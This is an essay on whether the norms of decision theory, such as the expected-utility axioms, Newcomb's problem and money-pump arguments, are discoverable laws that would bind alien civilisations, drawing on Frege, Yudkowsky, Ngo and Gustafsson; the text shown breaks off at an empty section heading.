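# Are the laws of decision theory like physical facts, and would future civilisations be bound by them?

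## Decision theory and the three questions about its laws

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and what it believes. Any specific theory of this kind is also called a decision theory, so people speak of rival decision theories. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act. It is usually a person, but the formulas contain nothing specific to humans and would apply just as well to a firm, a computer program or a species on another planet.

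Economists often use the same mathematics for a separate purpose, to describe or predict what people actually do. People depart from the theory in many ordinary situations, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that this does not settle how they should choose. The question about laws concerns the rules for how people should choose. Some thinkers hold that these rules are there to be discovered, much as physical laws are, so that any sufficiently capable civilisation would find and accept them. Others take them to be conventions, tools, or expressions of what we happen to care about.

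### Preference, probability and utility

An agent prefers one option to another when it judges that option more desirable, or more worth choosing. Some economists define preference by the choices themselves, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take it to be a judgement that explains the choices. Probability measures how likely an outcome is, and decision theorists mostly read it as the agent's degree of confidence. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome. It need not track money or pleasure, or be selfish. Someone who would rather give to charity than buy a lavish dinner assigns the gift the higher utility.

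The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Under expected utility theory, the agent should pick the option with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and wonders whether to take an umbrella. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella is worth 5 to her, staying dry without one is worth 10, and getting wet is worth 0. Taking the umbrella gives her 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

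Now suppose she ranks the three outcomes in the same order but the numbers are 4, 2 and 8. Taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the advice is now that she should leave it. The advice therefore depends on the size of the gaps between her preferences as well as their order.

One can measure the gaps by offering gambles. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. One can offer her a choice between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery between the other two cities, then raise the chance of Cardiff until she has no preference between the two options. If that happens when the chance is three quarters, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Setting Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1 puts Bangkok at 0.75, and setting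 them at 1 and 5 puts it at 4.

The same method explains why a sensible person can turn down a gamble that pays more on average. In *Decision Theory FAQ*, an online guide, crazy88 gives the example of a choice between $1 million for certain and an even chance of $3 million or nothing. The gamble pays $1.5 million on average, but to somebody with no money the first million may matter far more than the next two. If $0, $1 million and $3 million have utilities of 0, 1,000 and 1,500, the sure million has an expected utility of 1,000 and the gamble only 750.

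### The four axioms and what their theorem proves

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out the best-known argument for weighing outcomes in this way rather than, say, always guarding against the worst case. They started from an agent's preferences among lotteries, without assuming that the agent maximises anything. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. The four conditions they placed on these preferences are the axioms of choice behaviour, or "the axioms" for short.

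- Completeness: faced with any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. It can rank teaching two people to read against helping two others live to sixty, or else it counts them as equally good.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water.
- Continuity: if one outcome is best, another worst and a third in between, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in between. With $1 million, death and no change as the outcomes, there is some risk of death small enough to make the agent indifferent between taking the gamble for the million and staying as it is.
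- Independence: an agent that prefers an apple to an orange also prefers a 55% chance of an apple, and otherwise cholera, to a 55% chance of an orange, and otherwise cholera. Mixing the same third thing into both sides changes nothing.

Continuity is the axiom that tends to shock people, who say they would never risk their lives for $10. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped.

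The theorem covers a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries that can be built from them. An agent's preferences over these lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function under which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. That function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, so if *u* works, the functions that work are exactly those of the form *au* + *b* with *a* positive. Preferences that satisfy the axioms are called coherent. A coherent agent need not calculate expected utilities. The theorem implies nothing about its psychology except that its preferences match those of someone who does.

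Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem places no limit on what an agent wants, so a miser and a saint can both be coherent. It takes probabilities as given, though the statistician Leonard Savage later used a longer list of axioms to derive an agent's probabilities from its preferences as well. The theorem also does not show that anyone should have coherent preferences. crazy88 splits the usual argument that rational agents maximise expected utility into two premises. The first, that coherent agents maximise expected utility, is the theorem. The second, that rational agents are coherent, needs its own defence. The usual defence appeals to money pumps, series of trades that each look acceptable to an incoherent agent but leave it worse off by its own preferences. Not everyone accepts this defence; many philosophers, for instance, deny that rationality requires completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia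 of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing view but lists infinite value, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk as major challenges to it.

So a distant civilisation with good mathematicians could prove the theorem, and presumably would if it took an interest. That would be a mathematical discovery. Whether the civilisation then had any reason to make its preferences more consistent is a separate question.

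### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

Even people who accept expected utility disagree about how to calculate it. The formula uses the probability of each outcome *if* the agent performs the act, and that "if" can be understood in more than one way. The difference doesn't matter in the umbrella case, since carrying an umbrella neither causes rain nor is a sign of it. It does matter in a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb. The philosopher Robert Nozick first published the puzzle in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969), where he suggested that readers might picture its central character as a friendly being from another planet.

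This being predicts people's choices, and in the version in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), it has been right 99% of the time. You face a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both. It has already made its prediction and gone away.

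| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you should choose the act with the best expected results, treating the act itself as evidence about the world. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there. Treating dollars as utility, one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. Taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty, so it is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking one box. With these prizes, it does so whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, uses this low threshold to describe versions of the problem that would need no technology beyond today's.

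According to causal decision theory (CDT), you should choose the act that would cause the best expected results. Nothing you do now can put money into the opaque box or take it out. If *p* is the probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which is exactly $1,000 more whatever *p* is. Whether the being predicted one box or two, taking both leaves you $1,000 better off than taking one, so under CDT you should take both. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants you to get as much as possible. Whatever she saw, she would advise you to take both.

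Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT), under which you choose as if you were fixing the output of your decision procedure wherever anything runs or predicts that procedure. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Neither affects the other, but if both work, both will give 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048. An accurate predictor contains something like a second calculator working on your problem, so if your procedure outputs "one box", the predictor's model of it very probably did too. The expected payoffs under FDT are therefore the same as under EDT, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, so you take one box.

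FDT and EDT reach that answer by different reasoning, though, and they can disagree in other cases. Suppose that smoking is harmless but that a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. In its standard form, EDT says not to smoke, because smoking would be evidence that you have the lesion. FDT and CDT both say to smoke if you enjoy it. The lesion does not contain a model of your reasoning, so a different decision would not change it.

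Neal counts fifty-seven years of debate over Newcomb's problem without a consensus. Oddly, the two older camps have almost nothing factual to argue about.

### Realism and anti-realism

*Realism and Rationality* points out how odd this is. Supporters of CDT and supporters of EDT agree about how any given agent will behave when it meets the predictor and how much money it is likely to take home. They disagree about which act the agent *should* choose, and further details about boxes or brains seem unlikely to resolve that.

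Normative realism is the view that there are facts about what agents should do or believe. Anti-realism denies this. One kind of anti-realist, the error theorist, holds that all claims about what people should do are false. Another kind, the non-cognitivist, holds that such sentences work more like cheers and are not really claims, so "you should maximise expected utility" means something like "hurrah for maximising expected utility". If anti-realism is true, then no decision theory is the correct one, at least in the sense philosophers usually intend. Many other claims would still be true, including the theorem about the four axioms and the claim that people who take one box tend to leave with more money.

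Some philosophers who call themselves realists think "should" is just shorthand for an ordinary fact, such as which act maximises expected utility. The essay counts them among the anti-realists for this purpose, and relays an objection from the philosopher Derek Parfit. If "you should take this gamble" only meant "this gamble maximises expected utility", a defender of expected utility would be uttering a tautology, and a critic who prefers to play safe would be making an obvious mistake about words. But they appear to be having a real disagreement, which is a decent reason to think "should" means something more. It is not much of a reason to think there are any facts that fit this further meaning. The essay is sympathetic to realism, but admits that such facts look suspicious and that it is hard to see how we could know them.

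### One civilisation, three questions

We can ask three questions about a hypothetical civilisation that arose around another star and spread across much of its galaxy. Its mathematics and engineering are far ahead of ours, and it has never heard of us. Are there facts about how it should choose? Would it come to accept them? Would they bind it, that is, give it a reason to comply whether or not it felt moved to?

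People often run these questions together. *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* includes a view on which there are facts about which decision theory one should use, and species that build intergalactic civilisations tend to discover them. The second claim could be false even if the first were true. Suppose it is a fact that one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The civilisation might still believe in EDT, which recommends taking one, for a million years. A false theory of gravity would make its ships miss their targets, but a false decision theory need not produce any such signal, because each theory has its own standard of success. Followers of EDT would count the million that one-boxers get, and followers of CDT the $1,000 that one-boxers give up. Argument might still lead the civilisation to the truth where experiment could not. The human record on Newcomb's problem is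 not encouraging, but half a century of work by a small number of philosophers is weak evidence about what a galactic civilisation could manage.

Agreement between species on a decision theory would not establish that there are facts about how one should choose, either. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two species that independently develop and adopt the same decision theory, and they compare this to humans and aliens each discovering the axioms of arithmetic. They say we might then talk of laws of nature or logical structures that explain the match, although they stay neutral on whether such things exist. But both species could also have adopted the theory simply because it is useful. Perhaps every technological species invents the knife, because knives are useful to creatures with almost any aims, and nobody would infer from this a further fact that one *should* have knives.

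Suppose our civilisation accepts the axioms and teaches them in every school on every planet, and one settlement discovers that its preferences violate independence. Universal acceptance of the rule doesn't give the settlement a reason to change them, because everyone could be wrong. The prospect of losing resources is a better reason, but only if the losses are likely and the settlement minds them. The rule binds a settlement that doesn't mind only if there is a fact about what it should do, of the kind that realists believe in and anti-realists reject. Such a fact would bind the settlement whether or not the schools had ever taught the rule.

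This is also why it matters what sort of fact people mean when they say there are facts about how to choose. "Agents with intransitive preferences can lose money through a series of trades" is a fact about what happens to agents. The civilisation could know this and not care. Its members might also learn that natural selection led their ancestors to respect transitivity because doing so helped them survive, and would have done so whether or not the rule was true. They could keep following the rule out of habit or because it benefits them, while wondering whether they had ever had any other reason to.

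## What it means to call a rule of choice a law

People who call transitivity a law of rational choice can mean three different things. They may mean the theorem that if an agent's preferences are transitive and satisfy the other three axioms, a utility function represents them. They may mean a regularity in behaviour, that agents of some kind in fact have transitive preferences. Or they may mean a norm, that agents should have transitive preferences whether or not they do. These are easy to confuse because the sentence "rational agents have transitive preferences" can express any of them.

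### Theorem, regularity and norm

We can compare a rule of choice with a law of physics, such as the law that nothing travels faster than light. If a spacecraft did travel faster, physicists would conclude that they had got the law wrong rather than fault the spacecraft. We also expect alien physicists to find the same limit, perhaps in unfamiliar notation, because it holds where they live too.

| | Can anything break it? | What evidence bears on it? | Would aliens find it? |
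|---|---|---|---|
| Physical law | No | Observation and experiment | Yes, if they investigated |
| Theorem | No | Proof | Yes, if they studied the same axioms |
| Regularity in behaviour | Yes, if it is only a tendency | Observation of agents | They could find it in us, but it might not hold of them |
| Norm | Yes, and it may stand all the same | Disputed | Disputed |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers only agents that satisfy its axioms, so an agent that violates the independence axiom is not a counterexample. No experiment provides evidence for or against the theorem. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, contrasts scientific theories, which have to match observations, with mathematics, whose axioms need not match anything in reality.

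Observation can test regularities in how agents choose, and the strict ones fit the evidence poorly, since people often depart from expected utility theory. A looser regularity could still hold. Perhaps agents under heavy competition tend towards coherent preferences. That would be more like a generalisation in biology than like the speed of light, and whether it applied to another species would depend on the species.

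Agents can break a norm without refuting it. A norm only has a point if agents can break it, which is why nobody needs to forbid travel faster than light. But if disobedience doesn't count against a norm, it is hard to say what would. Decision theorists argue for norms from theorems, from imagined cases and from what happens to people who ignore them, and they disagree about how much any of this proves. So somebody who goes from "it is a theorem" to "it is a law" to "you must obey it" has moved to a different kind of claim.

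### Frege's laws of truth

Logicians have faced the same ambiguity. Between about 1890 and 1914, German-speaking philosophers argued over psychologism, the view that logic is part of psychology. The mathematician and philosopher Gottlob Frege attacked this view in the preface to his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893). He complained that the word "law" covers both descriptions, such as the laws of physics, and prescriptions, such as moral laws (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Psychologism*, 2007). The phrase "laws of thought" then makes the two easy to confuse.

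Frege thought the laws of logic were descriptions first, and that any true description, including those in geometry and physics, gives rise to a prescription to think in accordance with it. Evnine (2019), in *Frege on the Relations between Logic and Thought*, puts this advice in conditional form: if you want to think the truth about physics, you should accept the laws of physics.

For Frege, logic describes what is true, while psychology describes what people take to be true. His example was the principle of identity, which as a law of truth is the claim that every object is identical with itself. Under psychologism, he said, it becomes the claim that people in 1893 cannot acknowledge an object as being different from itself. Evnine thinks the date is unfair, since a scientist whose evidence about gold stops in a certain year is still making a claim about gold in general. But the two readings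 differ even without the date, because evidence about people could overturn the psychological claim but not the claim about objects. Frege called the laws of truth "boundary stones set in an eternal foundation", which our thinking can overrun but not move. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Logic*, he also took them to apply to any subject matter.

Frege then imagined beings whose laws of thought contradict ours, whom later philosophers call logical aliens. They reject something like the law of non-contradiction on principle, rather than through the occasional slips in reasoning that we all make. Frege was arguing against Benno Erdmann, who equated truth with general agreement and thought that the laws of logic might be necessary only for humans. Erdmann's view implies that one set of laws holds for the aliens and another for us. Frege thought we should call the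 aliens mad. If truth does not depend on anybody's acknowledging it, a whole species can be wrong. *Logical Aliens?* (2022) also argues that beings who thought in contradiction to the basic laws of logic would be in error.

Edmund Husserl had argued along similar lines that the same judgement cannot be true for one species and false for another, but Wilhelm Jerusalem answered that two species with totally different constitutions might have no judgements in common, so the question would not arise. Frege himself admitted that logic cannot justify its most basic laws. We might say that our nature forces us to accept them, but he insisted that this would no longer be a logical justification. So he had no proof that the aliens were wrong, and perhaps nobody could produce one that the aliens would accept. His argument does show that neither universal agreement nor an inability to think otherwise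 makes a belief right.

It is also unclear whether such beings would be thinking at all. Someone who ignores every rule of chess isn't playing chess. Evnine finds a similar idea in Frege, that thought cannot exist unless it conforms at least partly to the norms of logic. If that is right, the norm implies a regularity, namely that anything that thinks will be somewhat logical.

### What carries over from logic to choice

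Frege's warning about agreement also applies here. Even if every civilisation in the galaxy respected the independence axiom, that would show only what agents take to be rational.

Frege's foundation for the norms of logic is harder to carry over to decision theory. He could rest those norms on the fact that beliefs can be true or false, which hardly anyone doubts. But applying his way of turning descriptions into prescriptions to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem yields only the advice to believe the theorem, not the advice to satisfy its axioms, which is what people usually want from it. To get that advice in Frege's way, there would have to be truths about which options are worth choosing, which our preferences could match or miss. A normative realist may well think there are such truths, though a preference for tea over coffee doesn't look like an attempt to match anything.

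Evnine raises the difficulty for Frege that logic leads to true conclusions only from true premises, so by itself it helps us to think coherently but not truly. Similarly, the axioms of decision theory make preferences coherent but not necessarily good, so a miser can satisfy them. A logician can at least explain why someone who wants the truth should care about coherence, since inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true. The usual reason given for caring about coherent preferences is that incoherent ones leave the agent worse off, but that claim needs its own argument.

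The idea that thinking has to be partly logical also has a counterpart for choice. If a creature's preferences reversed at random from one moment to the next, we might doubt that it had preferences at all. Any civilisation we could recognise as making choices would then be at least roughly coherent, but it wouldn't have to obey every axiom of decision theory. Someone who violates the independence axiom over a few odd gambles is still choosing, just as someone who commits a fallacy is still thinking.

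Husserl held that norms always rest on facts that are not themselves norms. For example, "if you want to ride well, you ought to control the horse" rests on the fact that nobody can ride well without controlling the horse. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Richard Kroner replied in 1909 that this works only for norms with an "if you want" in them. He thought courage belongs to our idea of a good warrior because warriors ought to have it, so "a warrior ought to be courageous" does not rest on a fact about what a good warrior is. He said the same of "every reasoner ought to think what is true". In decision theory, a theorem could support "if you want to avoid a certain loss, avoid these preferences", which is like the advice about horses, but it could not alone support "every agent ought to be coherent", which is like the remark about warriors.

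### Yudkowsky's comparison with thermodynamics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed functional decision theory with Nate Soares, argues that rationality has laws much as physics does. *No One Can Exempt You From Rationality's Laws* (2007) begins with people's habit of treating rationality as a set of social obligations. People accused of believing something without evidence, for example, sometimes reply that their accusers do it too. That can work between people, and a judge may decide to penalise neither party to a contract if both behaved equally badly, but if two engineers design their engines equally badly, neither engine will run.

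Yudkowsky holds that the rules for forming beliefs are laws as fully as the second law of thermodynamics is. Forming a reliable belief takes a calculable amount of evidence, just as cooling a refrigerator takes a calculable minimum of energy. You could in principle draw an accurate street map of New York from your living room, with the blinds closed, no internet and no previous visit, but this is extremely unlikely, as is a cup of water freezing by itself at room temperature. Even if the whole human species voted that you shouldn't have to visit New York, the vote wouldn't make your map accurate. In *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition* (2008), he made the comparison more literal, arguing that observation is a physical process and that a mind does thermodynamic work when it forms accurate beliefs.

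This is a good argument about belief. People violate the norm "believe only on evidence" every day, but they can't form reliably accurate beliefs without evidence. This matters to them because they already want their beliefs to be accurate. A similar argument about choice would need some counterpart to accuracy.

Yudkowsky deals with choice more directly in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018). He was responding to the writer David Chapman, who describes rationality as a bag of tricks that suit different situations and doubted the worth of a standard that nobody can meet even in principle. Yudkowsky imagines a maze with a shortest path that the walker can't see. A walker with a poor memory may do best to keep one hand on the left-hand wall. Suppose the maze's owner truthfully calls out that a right turn here lies on the shortest path. The walker may still be wise to turn left, since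 breaking the rule once could leave them circling a block of walls that doesn't connect to the exit. The left-hand rule is a tool that works well in some mazes for some walkers, whereas it is simply true that a shortest path exists. Because it exists, we can ask how much a better tool could improve on the rule.

Yudkowsky treats the triangle inequality in the same way. Walking straight from A to C is never longer than walking from A to C by way of B. That doesn't mean you should walk straight to C. The route might have stairs and someone in your party might use a wheelchair, you might not know which route is which, or you might do better to cycle round the outside. The inequality holds even when walking straight is a bad idea. Yudkowsky wants us to read theorems about coherence as facts of this kind. An agent that is incoherent in a particular way is following a dominated strategy, which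 means some other strategy would do at least as well however things turned out, and sometimes better. He says this is true whether or not the agent cares, and "even if you own a bicycle".

So Yudkowsky's laws of choice are theorems, and aliens could find them as they could find the triangle inequality. This also answers Chapman's doubt fairly well. No real engine is as efficient as an ideal Carnot engine, but engineers can still use the comparison to see where theirs is wasting heat. But as theorems, the laws have no authority over anyone who doesn't share the relevant aim. By Yudkowsky's own account, the facts become advice only if we want shorter paths, or accurate beliefs, or not to lose what we could have kept. He thinks this step is small because the facts lie so close to things we want, and he is probably right for most people. The title of his earlier essay is then true in the limited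 sense that nobody can exempt you from the consequences of being incoherent. It doesn't settle whether you ought to mind them.

### Masrani's objection

Vaden Masrani, a machine learning researcher, denies that these are laws. In *The Credence Assumption* (2021), he criticises Cox's theorem, which people use to argue that degrees of belief must follow the rules of probability. The theorem assumes that the strength of a belief is a single real number, that your confidence in not-P is a function of your confidence in P, and that your confidence in "P and Q" is a function of your confidence in Q and your confidence in P given Q. If these assumptions hold, your degrees of belief have the same mathematical structure as probabilities.

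Masrani calls the premise about single numbers the credence assumption, and he declines to make it. The premise is not trivial, since it implies that any two propositions can be compared in plausibility, however unrelated they are. Kevin Van Horn, whose guide to the theorem Masrani quotes, calls this arguably the most fundamental difference between Bayesians, who represent uncertainty with probabilities, and everyone else. Masrani objects that real laws of nature rule things out whatever we assume. We can't travel faster than light by adopting a different premise, but the supposed laws of rationality "disappear once we stop believing in them". He uses decision theory as a tool in his research, and loosely in poker, but for important decisions he talks to people, brainstorms and asks for advice. Law-thinkers accept that one can work like this. LessWrong's *Law-Thinking* describes "toolbox-thinkers"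 who use Bayes's theorem or decision theory without treating either as a standard to measure things against.

Masrani is right that we are free to reject the premises of Cox's theorem, and anyone who goes from the theorem to "you must have credences" needs to defend those premises. But rejecting them only puts him outside the theorem's scope, and the theorem remains true. Similarly, the angles of a flat triangle add up to 180 degrees even though those of a triangle drawn on a globe add up to more. His refusal doesn't affect the thermodynamic argument either, because a mapmaker who won't put numbers on beliefs still can't draw an accurate map of New York without observing the city.

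A claim can also be true of an agent that doesn't assume it. Masrani describes an agent who would pay 90 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if some event happens, and 90 cents for another that returns a dollar if it doesn't. That agent pays $1.80, gets back $1.00 and loses 80 cents, whatever it assumes about the nature of belief. If it would turn down one of the bets, this argument no longer applies to it, and we have to ask what it would lose by turning down bets.

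Completeness raises the same issue for choice. It makes any two options comparable in value, just as the credence assumption makes any two propositions comparable in plausibility. A civilisation that left some of its options unranked would not have made a mathematical mistake. Its mathematicians could prove von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and correctly add that it didn't apply to them, because it assumes completeness.

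### Momentum and fitness

A theorem about ideal agents could also be true but have little to do with real ones. In 2018, the AI researcher Richard Ngo explored a doubt of this kind by comparing momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can describe momentum with precise equations and prove things about it. Fitness matters just as much to biologists, but they can't write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits. They would more or less have to describe the entire organism and its environment.

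Ngo used "realism about rationality" for the outlook on which rationality is like momentum. People with this outlook find it natural that there is an ideal decision theory, that a given body of evidence supports one objectively right level of confidence, and that contradictory preferences are really bad even when they lead to no clear harm. Ngo was sceptical, in part because intelligence looks so messy in humans, animals and neural networks. His "realism" differs from normative realism. Someone could expect a simple theory of agents but deny that there are facts about what agents should do, or accept such facts but expect a full statement of them to be very long.

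A conversation about ethics prompted him. Ngo had said he could accept some contradictions in his moral preferences, because evolution gave us a jumble of intuitions. A friend compared this to having an intuition that 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17) and taking it as an axiom. Ngo thought morality was more like taste in food. The friend then predicted that such a contradiction would break Ngo's thought processes if someone scaled him up to be much more intelligent, but Ngo doubted that there was any one correct way to scale him up. If the friend was right, sufficiently capable minds in our distant civilisation will tend to be consistent, and perhaps consistent in the same way, whereas Ngo's view allows them to be brilliant and still hold preferences that contradict each other.

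Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, thought rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, but he didn't think much followed from this. He argued that biologists can't write down an organism's fitness function, yet would be much worse off without the theory of evolution. Another participant objected that people build on concepts like momentum because the predictions are so precise, and that they have built little on fitness. Demski offered the counterexample of kin selection, the theory of how natural selection can favour helping one's relatives.

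Ngo accepted some of this but now doubted whether perfect rationality exists. One organism can be fitter than another without there being any such thing as perfect fitness, and perhaps one agent can likewise be more intelligent than another without there being perfect rationality. Demski had some sympathy with this, though he pointed out that part of the research Ngo had in mind was about agents with limited computing power. Ngo's new doubt is better than his original one, and it bears on Yudkowsky's maze. The maze has a shortest path even if nobody can find it, and Ngo was asking whether rationality has an equivalent.

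He later changed his mind, in stages. In *Science-informed normativity* (2022), he proposed asking how far different conceptions of rationality would converge as our understanding of the world improved. He had become more hopeful because results in fields such as probability theory, game theory and decision theory were increasingly constraining rational behaviour. Functional decision theory particularly impressed him because it can lead a selfish agent to choose more as an altruist would. His best guess was still that no complete account of rationality exists, much as there are limits to what a system of mathematical axioms can prove. He defined "normative realism" as the position that conceptions of rationality strongly converge, whereas the more usual definition does not require agreement.

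Ngo reversed his position more fully in 2025, in the discussion of Altair's essay. A commenter sceptical of mathematical theories of agency had quoted Ngo's old argument that planetary motion is easy to capture in equations, but people who study what makes us happy or what makes start-ups succeed can get further by experiment, while theorists write ever more elegant equations with unjustified simplifications. Ngo replied that he had changed his position dramatically and now held something very close to what he used to call rationality realism, though he would have to reread his essay to see how close. He now thought we should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. His change of mind deserves some attention because he knew the sceptical case so well, but he gave few reasons there, and when another reader asked for a write-up, he could only link to the closest thing he had.

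## Whether the axioms follow from the costs of breaking them

The claim that agents who break the axioms lose by their own standards is the best candidate for a law of choice that anyone could discover. It is well supported for part of transitivity, but for the other axioms it needs extra assumptions, some of which are doubtful.

### Paying $15 for your own car

Suppose a trader owns a sedan. She prefers a motorcycle to the sedan, a sports car to the motorcycle, and the sedan to the sports car, and she would pay $5 for each swap. A dealer who knows this makes her three offers.

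1. She hands over the sedan and $5 and gets the motorcycle.
2. She hands over the motorcycle and $5 and gets the sports car.
3. She hands over the sports car and $5 and gets the sedan.

She now has the car she started with and $15 less, and the dealer can begin again.

An intelligent person can have preferences like these. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book-length defence of the axioms, opens with an academic in 1955 who is choosing between a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. He prefers the more prestigious of any two neighbouring ranks, because the pay is nearly the same. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship, because it pays $1,000 more. A corrupt dean who charges $20 a swap can take $60 from him in three swaps and leave him with his original contract.

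As an argument for an axiom, the story has four premises:

- The agent would accept each trade.
- We have described the outcomes correctly, so the sedan at the end really is the same outcome as the sedan at the beginning, apart from the money.
- Losing money in this way shows that the agent's preferences are irrational.
- The remedy is to obey the axiom.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, still explains why we might expect agents to maximise expected utility with the example of an agent that pays to trade round a cycle of preferences, ending up with what it started with. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one example, and each premise of the argument has its critics.

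### Seeing the trades coming

An obvious reply is that the trader would foresee the loss and avoid it. Suppose she knows all three offers in advance and works backwards from the last. If she held the sports car, she would pay to get the sedan back, so accepting the second trade would leave her with the sedan and $15 less than she started with. She would rather keep the motorcycle, so she accepts the first trade and refuses the second. The money pump fails, because she has paid only $5 and has a motorcycle she wanted.

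But the dealer can rearrange his offers. This time the swaps are free, and he leaves as soon as she accepts anything. He first offers to leave at once for $5. If she refuses, he offers the sports car for her sedan, and if she refuses again, he offers the motorcycle for it. She would accept the motorcycle, since she prefers it to the sedan. So when he offers the sports car, she is choosing between the sports car and the motorcycle, and she would take the sports car. At the start, then, she is choosing between paying $5 to keep the sedan and ending up with the sports car. She prefers to keep the sedan, so she pays, even though she could have kept it for free by refusing all three offers.

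Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, explain why the order matters. Earlier pumps against agents with foresight relied on the strange assumption that an agent would still trust itself to choose rationally after choosing irrationally. In their pump, an agent who reasons backwards always makes the choice that ends the dealings, so the argument doesn't need that assumption. In Gustafsson's extended version, the agent pays more than $1,000,000.

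The trader could also resolve at the start to refuse every offer, and then do so, which philosophers call resolute choice. Gustafsson objects that when the dealer offers the motorcycle, the trader still prefers it to the sedan. If that preference reflects everything she cares about, refusing means acting against it. If she comes to prefer the sedan, she escapes the pump by giving up her cyclic preferences, which is what the argument was meant to show she should do. This objection seems right about cyclic preferences, though resolute choice is a better defence of other preferences.

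### What the money bought

A commenter on the essay *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, which denies that there is a fact about which decision theory is best, questions how the outcomes are described. The commenter imagines buying a used sedan for $10,000 on Monday, swapping it plus $5 for a Harley-Davidson on Tuesday, swapping that plus $5 for a sports car on Wednesday, and selling the sports car for $9,995 on Thursday. The commenter loses $15 but has had three different vehicles to drive or admire, which plenty of people would call a bargain.

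They would be right, but then the commenter's preferences were never cyclic. The commenter wanted variety, and a sedan after two days of other vehicles is a different outcome from a sedan all week. The dealer could check this by doing all three trades on paper within a minute, while the vehicles stay parked outside. A trader who still pays $15 can't justify it by the driving, because there wasn't any.

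She could still reply that she values owning a sedan that she has just exchanged for a sports car. But if she may divide outcomes as finely as she likes, any series of choices is consistent with transitivity. Gustafsson avoids this by treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. He considers someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Perhaps staying at home makes this person a coward only when the alternative was mountaineering. A person may reasonably care about cowardice, so Gustafsson counts staying at home as two different outcomes, and the preferences are not cyclic. He does not think a person may reasonably care about having been pumped, for its own sake, because that loss is already a sunk cost.

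Most people would probably draw the line in the same places. But to know whether someone has broken transitivity, we now have to know what it is reasonable to care about, and the axioms were supposed to leave that open. Gustafsson accepts that this departs from a purely formal theory. We value a grandmother's ring above an exact copy, so it is hard to be sure a distant civilisation would be wrong to care about the history of its vehicles.

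A more modest approach is to describe the options in terms of what the agent cares about. If the trader cares only about which vehicle she ends up with and how much cash she has in the deal, the money pump works on her. Whether it works on another creature depends on what that creature cares about, which we would have to find out by studying it.

### Losses that never happen

Gustafsson assumes that if some preferences would force an agent into irrationality in even one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, because whether you are rational shouldn't depend on whom you happen to meet. He does not claim that corrupt deans are common, and he says he isn't trying to show that acyclic preferences are useful or that cycles are likely to do harm.

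A normative realist can accept this assumption, but it is awkward for someone who wants to derive the axioms from the losses that come from breaking them. If a civilisation has cyclic preferences over three styles of garden and nobody ever exploits them, it loses nothing. Its practical reason to resolve the cycle is only as strong as the chance of a loss. That chance might not be tiny, since cyclic preferences can also cause losses without an exploiter. For example, a government with cyclic preferences over three cities could keep moving its capital from one to the next, paying for each move.

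The argument may also prove too much. Imagine an endless series of offers, each of which adds a little to your money, on the condition that if you accept all of them you must give everything back and pay a penalty. Each offer looks good to someone who simply prefers more money to less, but accepting them all leaves that person worse off than accepting none. Gustafsson replies that an agent with foresight would not accept them all. He admits that such an agent still passes up a sure gain, since wherever it stops, it could have had more by stopping later. So he has to distinguish paying for what you could have kept for free, which he counts as a sign of irrationality, from merely missing a gain. The distinction is reasonable, but it means that showing an agent could have done better isn't enough to show that it was irrational.

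### From no cycles to transitivity

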